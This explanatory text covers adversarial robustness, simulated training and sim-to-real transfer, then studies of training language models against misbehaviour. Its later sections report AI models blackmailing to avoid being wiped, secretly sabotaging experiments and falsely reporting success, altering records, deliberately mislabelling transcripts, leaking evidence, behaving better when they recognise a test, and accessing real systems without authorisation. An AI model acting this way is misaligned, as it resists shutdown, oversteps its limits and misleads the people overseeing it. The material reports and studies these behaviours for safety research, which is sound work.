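Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks no model can resist two kinds of attack at once. They used Tsipras and colleagues' example, in which each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. With the numbers used earlier, the first attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.04. The second can make changes that total 2, all to one feature or divided among several. This attacker can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading the change over the 10,000 weak features moves their average by only 0.0002.

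| What the model relies on | Small shift to every feature | Large shift to one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% |
| Strong feature | 95% | 0% |

As with the earlier trade-off, no combination of features avoids the conflict. When the first attacker shifts the weak features of an input labelled +1, the result can look the same as an input labelled −1 whose strong feature the second attacker has flipped. A model's average accuracy over the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%, which it could get by always giving the same answer.

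Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for small shifts combined with rotations. They caution that real photographs are much more complicated than this example, so the size of any conflict has to be measured in experiments.

#### The measured losses

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one attack could change each colour value by up to 4. The other could change the photograph's 3,072 values by up to 2,000 in total, divided however the attacker liked. The last column gives accuracy against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two attacks for each photograph.

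| Attacks used in training | Ordinary photographs | Limit on each value | Limit on the total | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Limit on each value | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Limit on the total | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst of several | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Worst-of-several training gave the best protection against an attacker who could choose either attack. The model was 5.3 points less accurate than the first specialised model, and 3.7 points less accurate than the second, on the attack each was trained against. If resisting one attack didn't conflict with resisting the other, accuracy against the attacker with a free choice could have reached 66.2%. Both combined models scored 100% in training, and Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised examples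 because training didn't find features that resisted both attacks. If so, more data might recover some of the lost accuracy.

Training against three kinds of attack on handwritten digits gave a much worse result. Models trained on a single kind resisted it 72% to 91% of the time, but the best model trained on all three resisted the worst of them only 52.4% of the time. This was partly because training on all three hid the gradient that two of the attack searches followed, so those searches found little to train on.

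Training on each kind separately also leaves out mixtures. A digit-reading model trained on both noise and rotation classified 83.8% of digits correctly when the attacker could use only one, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. The road-sign company should therefore test fog and rain together as well as separately.

#### Training separate learners and combining them

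Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, tried to avoid the conflict by giving each task its own network. They trained three networks of the same design: the first on ordinary photographs, the second on attacks with a limit on the change to each colour value, and the third on attacks with a limit on the overall size of the change. A fourth set of weights slowly tracked a weighted average of the three. After 75 of the 120 passes through the data, they began copying this average back into the three networks every five passes, so that the networks didn't become too different to combine. The finished model is no larger than an ordinary one, but developers have to train three networks to get it.

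The researchers then tested the combined model on CIFAR-10 photographs with severe corruptions, such as glass blur and changed brightness, that none of the learners had trained on. With the smaller of two network sizes, the combined model's accuracy was 77.76%, compared with 75.20% for standard adversarial training.

This gain of 2.56 points is small. It removes about a tenth of the errors, and an existing method that trains on milder attacks had already reached 75.94%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by more, from 84.32% to 88.03%, so the model may have become better at recognising objects in general. The improvement also doesn't seem to come from the extra kind of attack. A version without the third learner scored 77.67%, and average training on both attacks in a single network scored 74.04%, lower than training on one attack. The larger network gained 4.8 points over standard adversarial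 training.

Training on more kinds of attack may even lower a model's accuracy on other challenges. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) combined three kinds within a single search and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy against the worst of them to 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-of-several training. When Wang and colleagues ran this method on the corrupted photographs, it scored 45.79%, almost 30 points below standard adversarial training. That would be severe over-specialisation, but the test should be repeated, because on a related set of photographs the same method scored 48.03% with the small network and 85.75% with the large one, and *Generalist++* doesn't explain the difference.

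#### Variety within one kind

Sometimes the training needs more varied examples of a single kind of challenge. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, like the sticker on the road sign, that makes a model overlook or misread an object. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) point out that separate searches for the most effective patch tend to produce similar ones, so a model trained on them may keep blind spots. The usual search took 49.4 hours to make one patch. Their method works on small random samples of the photographs and saves a patch after each. It made 25 patches in 112.55 hours, and these were more varied. The average success rate fell from 66.9% to 60.0%, which is a small loss if the patches are meant for training.

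### More opponents

A robot can overfit to an opponent even while that opponent is still learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an opponent controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It keeps leaning when the wind drops, and may fall over.

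With a population of opponents, the training program picks one at random for each attempt. If the robot leans north to beat one opponent, another can get more reward by blowing from the south. The robot can't lean both ways, so it has to learn a gait that works in either wind. The opponents start from different random weights, and nothing else forces them to differ.

Vinitsky and colleagues checked for overfitting by swapping opponents between training runs. Robots trained with one opponent scored well against it and very badly against opponents from other runs. Robots trained with three opponents did about equally well against their own opponents and those from other runs.

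The researchers then removed the opponents and changed the friction of individual body parts, which no opponent could do in training. The table gives the average reward in these held-out tests over ten training runs. The last column is for domain randomisation of friction and weight.

| Simulated machine | No opponent | One | Three | Five | Randomised physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
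| Two-legged runner | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The hopper's reward more than tripled with three opponents. The gains on the other two machines were much smaller, and the ant did about as well with one opponent as with several. Randomised physics did best on two machines but badly on the runner, where the policy learned to do well at low friction but not at other levels. A better-chosen range of friction corrected this. A population of opponents is therefore most useful when developers don't know which ranges to set.

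The extra opponents added little training time, because the total amount of simulated practice stayed the same and the opponents' calculations could run side by side. But with more opponents, each gets less practice, and the hopper's results peaked at three opponents. Vinitsky and colleagues don't have a firm explanation of why populations work, and they didn't test any physical robots.

### Real data

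Real examples can correct errors that every simulated world shares. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, lists three uses for them: training the policy, calibrating the simulator and checking the result. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) explains that training on a mixture of real and simulated data optimises a biased estimate of real performance. Only a test on real data can show whether the simulated data helped, so the company should set aside the examples for checking before allocating the rest.

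**Fitting the simulator** means adjusting its settings until it reproduces real measurements. Suppose the car from the braking example stops in 9.1 m from 10 m/s on a test road. The friction is then 10² ÷ (2 × 9.81 × 9.1), or 0.56, and the developers can centre their range on that value. This takes few measurements, but training on a narrow range around 0.56 would specialise the car to that road as it was on the day of the test.

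**Mixing** means training on both sources at once. With α as the weight given to real examples, the loss is

α × loss on real examples + (1 − α) × loss on simulated examples.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, tested this on a robot arm that learned to push a T-shaped block to a target by imitating demonstrations. With only 10 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and with only 50 it succeeded in 10 of 20. The best mixtures with 500 or 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised the 2 successes to 14 and the 10 to 19. With 150 real demonstrations, the robot already succeeded every time, so adding simulated ones couldn't raise its success rate.

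The weight given to real examples matters because simulated ones can easily outnumber them. If developers pool 50 real demonstrations with 2,000 simulated ones, only 2.4% of the training is real unless they draw the real ones more often. Wei and colleagues found that performance was sensitive to this share, especially with 10 real demonstrations. Adding simulated demonstrations eventually stopped helping, and only more real ones raised the limit. In further tests between two simulators, accurate physics seemed to matter more than accurate pictures. Perfectly matched pictures made the policy perform worse because they no longer showed which simulator's physics applied.

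**Fine-tuning** means training in simulation first and on real examples afterwards. It did worse than mixing in Wei and colleagues' experiments, but it is simple to add to an existing model. Hutter-Mironovova (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data*, used it in a comparison of simulated, real and combined training. The task was to find and name fruit in photographs. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one closely enough. Each of the two tests used 100 real photographs.

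| Training images | Same plastic fruit and background | Real fruit, new background |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 0.978 | 0.748 |
| 100 real | 0.983 | 0.703 |
| 1,000 simulated | 0.626 | 0.565 |
| 5,000 simulated | 0.656 | 0.510 |
| 1,000 simulated, then 50 real | 0.974 | 0.747 |
| 5,000 simulated, then 50 real | 0.975 | 0.737 |
| 1,000 simulated, then 100 real | 0.983 | 0.743 |
| 5,000 simulated, then 100 real | 0.984 | 0.680 |

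Fifty real photographs were far more useful for training than 5,000 simulated ones. Hutter-Mironovova concludes that training on both improves robustness, but the improvement is mainly over training on simulated images alone. Only one of the four models trained on both clearly beat its real-only counterpart on the new fruit. Raising the number of simulated images from 1,000 to 5,000 slightly improved every score in the familiar setting but lowered every score in the new one, which looks like over-specialisation. With 100 test images and one reported result per model, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

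The two studies got different results on whether simulated data adds anything to real data, probably because their starting points differed. The fruit detector had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, so 50 more were enough. Wei and colleagues' robot had far too few demonstrations. *SP-TransientBench* (2026) found the same pattern within one task: simulated images helped when there were few real ones, but not when the full real set was used. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), however, a humanoid robot completed one task in 11 of 20 attempts after training on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations, and did better after training on the simulated ones alone.

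### When to stop

Rice and colleagues' early stopping, which counters robust overfitting, uses new examples of the trained attack. It can't detect a loss on difficulties that the training leaves out. A rule for over-specialisation has to use held-out kinds of challenge:

1. Before training, choose at least two held-out kinds for deciding when to stop, and reserve another for the final test.
2. Set the lowest ordinary performance that is acceptable.
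3. Save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals and run the tests on it.
4. Stop when the average held-out score has failed to beat its best for two checks in a row.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out average among those with acceptable ordinary performance. If two are too close to separate, keep the earlier one.

The next table applies the rule to the road-sign model, again with invented figures. The company holds out rain and low sun, reserves snow for the end and requires at least 94.5% on clear images.

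| Passes through the data | Simulated fog (trained) | Rain | Low sun | Held-out average | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 66% | 63% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% | 68% | 65% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 79% | 64% | 70% | 67% | 94.7% |
| 6 | 85% | 61% | 69% | 65% | 94.5% |
| 8 | 88% | 56% | 66% | 61% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 52% | 62% | 57% | 94.0% |

The held-out average peaks after four passes, while the score in simulated fog is still rising after ten. The average does not exceed 67% at either of the next two checks, so the company stops after eight passes and keeps the checkpoint from pass four. The last row shows the model from the first example, which the company would have got if it had tracked only the fog score.

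Stopping at pass four leaves the model 11 points less accurate in simulated fog than full training would. If a quarter of the gain transfers to real fog, as it did in the first example, the real loss is about 3 points, against a gain of 12 in rain. With 80% of signs in clear weather, 10% in fog and 10% in rain, the model stopped at pass four has an overall accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 87.5% for the original model and 86.9% for the fully trained one. Whether the training improves overall accuracy therefore depends on when it stops.

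The choice among passes two, four and six is less certain, because differences of 2 points could be chance. The company has also used rain and low sun to pick the checkpoint, so it needs the snow test. If the checkpoint from before training is the best, the company should drop or change the fog training. If failing at any one difficulty would be serious, it should use the lowest held-out score instead of the average.

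Researchers have had to stop training for a similar reason. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports ending one run after the fourth pass because further training favoured resistance to one kind of attack over the others.

### When to limit the system instead

More training is a poor investment when one failure is very costly, an attacker can keep trying, and a simple limit would remove most of the harm. Suppose fraudsters try 10,000 times a year to get refunds from the airline's agent. If 2% succeed and each success costs £2,000, the airline loses £400,000 a year. Training that halves the success rate saves £200,000 a year, but only until the fraudsters change their approach.

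The airline could instead have its booking system block any refund above £100 until staff approve it. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it works even when the agent doesn't recognise the fraud. If the agent is fooled as often as before but staff catch the larger frauds, the losses fall to £20,000. Checking 3,000 genuine customers a year at £5 each would add £15,000 in costs. OpenAI's Atlas browser agent combines retraining with a limit of this kind.

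Limits also make sense when the held-out scores have stopped rising, or when new opponents keep winning after every round of defence, as they did against the Go program. They help less when the system fails at a central part of its job. A self-driving car can slow down in heavy rain or hand over to its driver, but it still has to read road signs, and a limit strict enough to make every misreading harmless would stop it from driving at all.

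## Training language models on simulated dilemmas

A refund limit works because the airline knows which action it wants to prevent. An agent that reads a company's email, edits its files and sends messages can do harm in more ways than anyone can list. Developers therefore also use simulated dilemmas to train language models to behave well when a situation gives them a reason not to. As with fog and rain, developers need to know whether the gains carry over to situations outside the training.

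*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stopped a model from blackmailing people in tests, and why they didn't trust the first method that worked.

### Why chat training didn't cover agents

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in fictional honeypot scenarios. In one, the model handles email for an organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that the organisation is about to wipe it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him or accept being wiped. Kutasov and colleagues measured Claude's behaviour in this scenario and in two others, where the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

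Claude 4, then Anthropic's newest model family, sometimes chose blackmail. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations in which the model replied to a user's request. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it included no examples of an agent using software tools.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, or the behaviour might have been a side effect of training in other skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, where the model fell back on what it had learned in *pretraining*, the initial training on a huge collection of text. That text includes many science-fiction stories about dangerous AI, and a model that treats the test as the opening of such a story may continue it the way such stories usually go.

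The researchers think this reversion was largely responsible. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training partly depended on the name. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of stories about well-behaved AI systems. It misbehaved less in the honeypots than a model with otherwise identical training, even though none of the stories was about blackmail.

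Further reinforcement learning also made a smaller model behave better in the honeypots, which would be surprising if such training had caused the problem. But that run used only exercises aimed at preventing harm, so it is weaker evidence against the problem being a side effect of training in coding or other skills.

### Training on near-copies of the test

The team first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which another language model had classified the assistant's behaviour as good. This reduced Sonnet 4's misbehaviour rate, averaged over the three tests, only from 22% to 15%.

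In the next version, the researchers changed the responses by generating them with temporary instructions added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The most effective set told the assistant to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers deleted these temporary instructions before training so that the model would learn to respond this way without them.

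Two of the published responses show the difference. In one, generated without the instructions, an assistant is inspecting a damaged fishing boat when staff suggest by email that it sabotage a rival AI. It refuses, but most of its answer is about boat safety and the rival's poor record. In the other, generated with the instructions, an assistant could alter performance data to avoid losing a comparison with another system. It explains that this would falsify records, objects that the comparison is unfair, and decides to raise the matter through proper channels.

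| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with good behaviour and ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |

The results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement. They conclude that a model learns more from good reasons than from good actions alone. These reasons were explanations in the visible response, since the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. But the temporary instructions also told the assistant to defer to people, so the reasons may not account for the whole improvement.

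### Why a rate of 1% wasn't enough

The honeypots were no longer a held-out test, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the honeypots hadn't improved the audit results, which showed that transfer was limited. This was risky because the wider problem remained, but the honeypots could no longer be used to detect it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have had this weakness. Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic had not trained on the honeypots. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the honeypots contributed to the difference. It also doesn't show over-specialisation in the strict sense,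 since nobody reported that the training made Sonnet 4.5 worse than it would otherwise have been.

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known jailbreak. They rejected it here because they saw blackmail as one symptom of a broader failure.

### Advice to people facing dilemmas

In their alternative training data, the user rather than the assistant faces the ethical dilemma. The user asks for advice, and the assistant replies without having to take any action itself.

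In one example, a cybersecurity specialist at an electricity grid wants automated defences to act faster. Staff must approve any measure that could affect more than 10% of the network's capacity, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The specialist asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25%. The assistant won't choose a number. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, suggests allowing immediate action only where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and looks for ways to speed up human approval.

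Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies had. The model trained on advice also had the best overall misbehaviour score in an older version of the automated audit, ahead of the models trained on either quantity of near-copies. The saving is in the amount of training text. It doesn't count the computation needed to write the text, which took several steps:

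1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, into small sections.
2. For each section, generate situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message and any system prompt.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite these drafts. Among other faults, the simulated users tended to introduce themselves by name and explain more than real people would.
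5. Generate a response with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

The researchers then left out individual steps to see which mattered. Without step 4, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Without step 6, it rose to 19%.

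Training on advice without the final rewrite was hardly better than no extra training, and slightly worse than training on ten times as much text from the plain near-copies. Being unlike the test was not enough to make the data useful. The quality of the responses mattered far more than how realistic the requests were, whereas the writing assistants of Suh and colleagues depended heavily on realistic users. This may be because those assistants had to learn what people want, while Claude had to learn how to judge a situation.

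### Documents, stories and unused tools

If advice works by teaching principles, teaching the principles more directly should also help. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on artificial blog posts, articles and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and on fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% above, because they cover only the blackmail test and the models had received much less safety training.

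Question-and-answer versions of the same documents were less effective at teaching the model what the constitution says. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know which features of the stories produced the gain. The benefits of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, at least in the smaller model used to test this.

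Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to do better in the blackmail test, which is some evidence that they hadn't just learned to recite it. But the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. This is consistent with the earlier finding about names, and suggests that the models don't fully identify with the character they have learned about.

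The last experiment made a smaller change. In Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning exercises, a user typically made a harmful request with little or no system prompt. The researchers kept the requests unchanged, but wrote longer, more varied system prompts and added descriptions of software tools that were of no use for them. Mixing in these exercises still made the model improve faster in the honeypots.

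*Teaching Claude Why* describes this reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in its introduction, but as "small but significant" in its results section. The tools and the system prompts also changed together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the tools alone. A likely explanation is that the original exercises were so alike that the model had partly tied its good behaviour to plain conversations, and the extra variety (a remedy discussed in the previous section) weakened that link.

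All these results come from one laboratory, which wrote the training data, the tests and the constitution that defines good behaviour. Most of the experiments used small or mid-sized models. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5. It reports that Opus 4.5 scores 0% on the original tests, but these contain a finite set of scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. They also don't claim that the training would stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

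### New failures in the summer of 2026

Two months later, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They wrote new fictional situations, ran them with models from six developers, and revised them until they found serious failures. They then ran most scenarios 20 times with each model and used another language model to classify the results. Five of the Claude models were Opus 4.5 or later releases, so Anthropic had trained them with the newer methods.

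In one simulated dilemma, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, and its manager tells it to proceed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported success. None of the five Claude models interfered secretly, but in 39 of their 100 runs they blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team afterwards.

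**Hiding a payment.** The founder of a failing company asks an agent to alter records that show a suspicious payment to himself. The five Claude models altered the records in 14 of 100 runs. Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 8 of its 20 runs. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs.

In one test, Opus 4.8 had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to discourage such refusals in future models, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it was wrong in 3.3%. Adding an explicit option to decline reduced the 74.4% error rate to 16.7%. With a stricter definition of "non-compliant", Opus 4.8 was correct in 92.2% of attempts.

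In one run, Opus 4.5 found evidence that its company had overstated a safety result. The company's leaders told the model to drop the matter, and its attempts to contact outsiders failed. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a post leaking it to researchers at other companies.

Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against some models more than others, so these rates don't rank the models or estimate how often such failures happen in use. For instance, they chose mislabelling transcripts that involved values Claude models tend to defend. A score of 0% on the old honeypots didn't rule out failures in a new search, just as the Go program that resisted every known attack still lost to opponents newly trained against it.

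The models gave ethical arguments for returning a label they knew was false. Teaching a model to act on principles could make it more willing to put its own judgement above an honest answer. Lynch and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without the advice data, so their experiments can't show whether it does.

### Training against covert actions

OpenAI took a similar approach in a 2025 project with Apollo Research, which studies *scheming*. An AI schemes when it pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the researchers measured something simpler called *covert actions*, in which an AI deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

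*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research, 2025) describes how two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were trained to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and report the problem if it can't comply. The training scenarios covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The models were then tested on 26 much broader evaluations, which other researchers had built separately. These contained more than 180 situations, including sabotage and deliberately poor performance.

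| Share of test samples | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Model writes that it is being evaluated | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer in tests unlike the training scenarios, which is strong evidence of transfer between simulations. The improvement was much smaller in conversations that OpenAI had made representative of real use. Deception in these conversations, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code when the model hadn't, fell by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results can't be used to calculate how much of the improvement transferred, but the smaller gain is a reason not to expect a thirtyfold improvement in real use.

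Like the advice data, this training taught principles as well as behaviour, and it transferred better than Anthropic's plain near-copies. This result fits Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion, although the two projects used different models and different definitions of misbehaviour.

The remaining failures were rare but sometimes serious. In some, the model ignored the rules, and in a few it invented new ones. Apollo Research describes two harder tests. In one, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the training against covert actions. This largely suppressed the goal, but when they searched further, they found cases in which the model still pursued it. In the other, they continued training o4-mini on coding and other skills, and covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. Apollo Research concludes that the method isn't sufficient for future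 models.

### Telling better behaviour from better recognition of tests

The second row of the table makes the first harder to interpret. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, its score can improve because it recognises more tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it thinks are real and none that it thinks are tests. Before training, it recognises 20% of the tests, so its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. After training, it recognises 80% of them, and the measured rate falls to 2%, even though the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

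To test this, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. Removing remarks about being evaluated made covert actions more common, and inserting such remarks made them less common. Evaluation awareness therefore caused some of the good behaviour.

The edits don't show how much of the improvement came from the models recognising that they were being evaluated, but the table gives a rough limit for the recognition they put into words. After training, o3 mentioned being evaluated in 4.5% of samples. Even if that had prevented a covert action in every one of them, it would explain only about 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall in covert actions. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives up to 5.5 points of an 8.4-point fall, so recognition could account for more of its improvement. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, and neither the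 edits nor the calculation would detect that.

Researchers can test whether a model recognises an evaluation without saying so by changing its internal activity. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Its perfect score on the original test therefore depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

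This awareness can also grow without training against misbehaviour. During an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve the model's skills and included no safety training, the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Models also don't always behave better when they recognise a possible test. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't.

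Models can also make the opposite mistake of treating a real situation as a simulated one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic said they had treated the real systems as part of a simulated exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now attributes their conclusions partly to biased reasoning that disregarded clear evidence, and says one model recognised that its target was real but assumed the exercise included it. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced this kind of biased reasoning in a held-out test.
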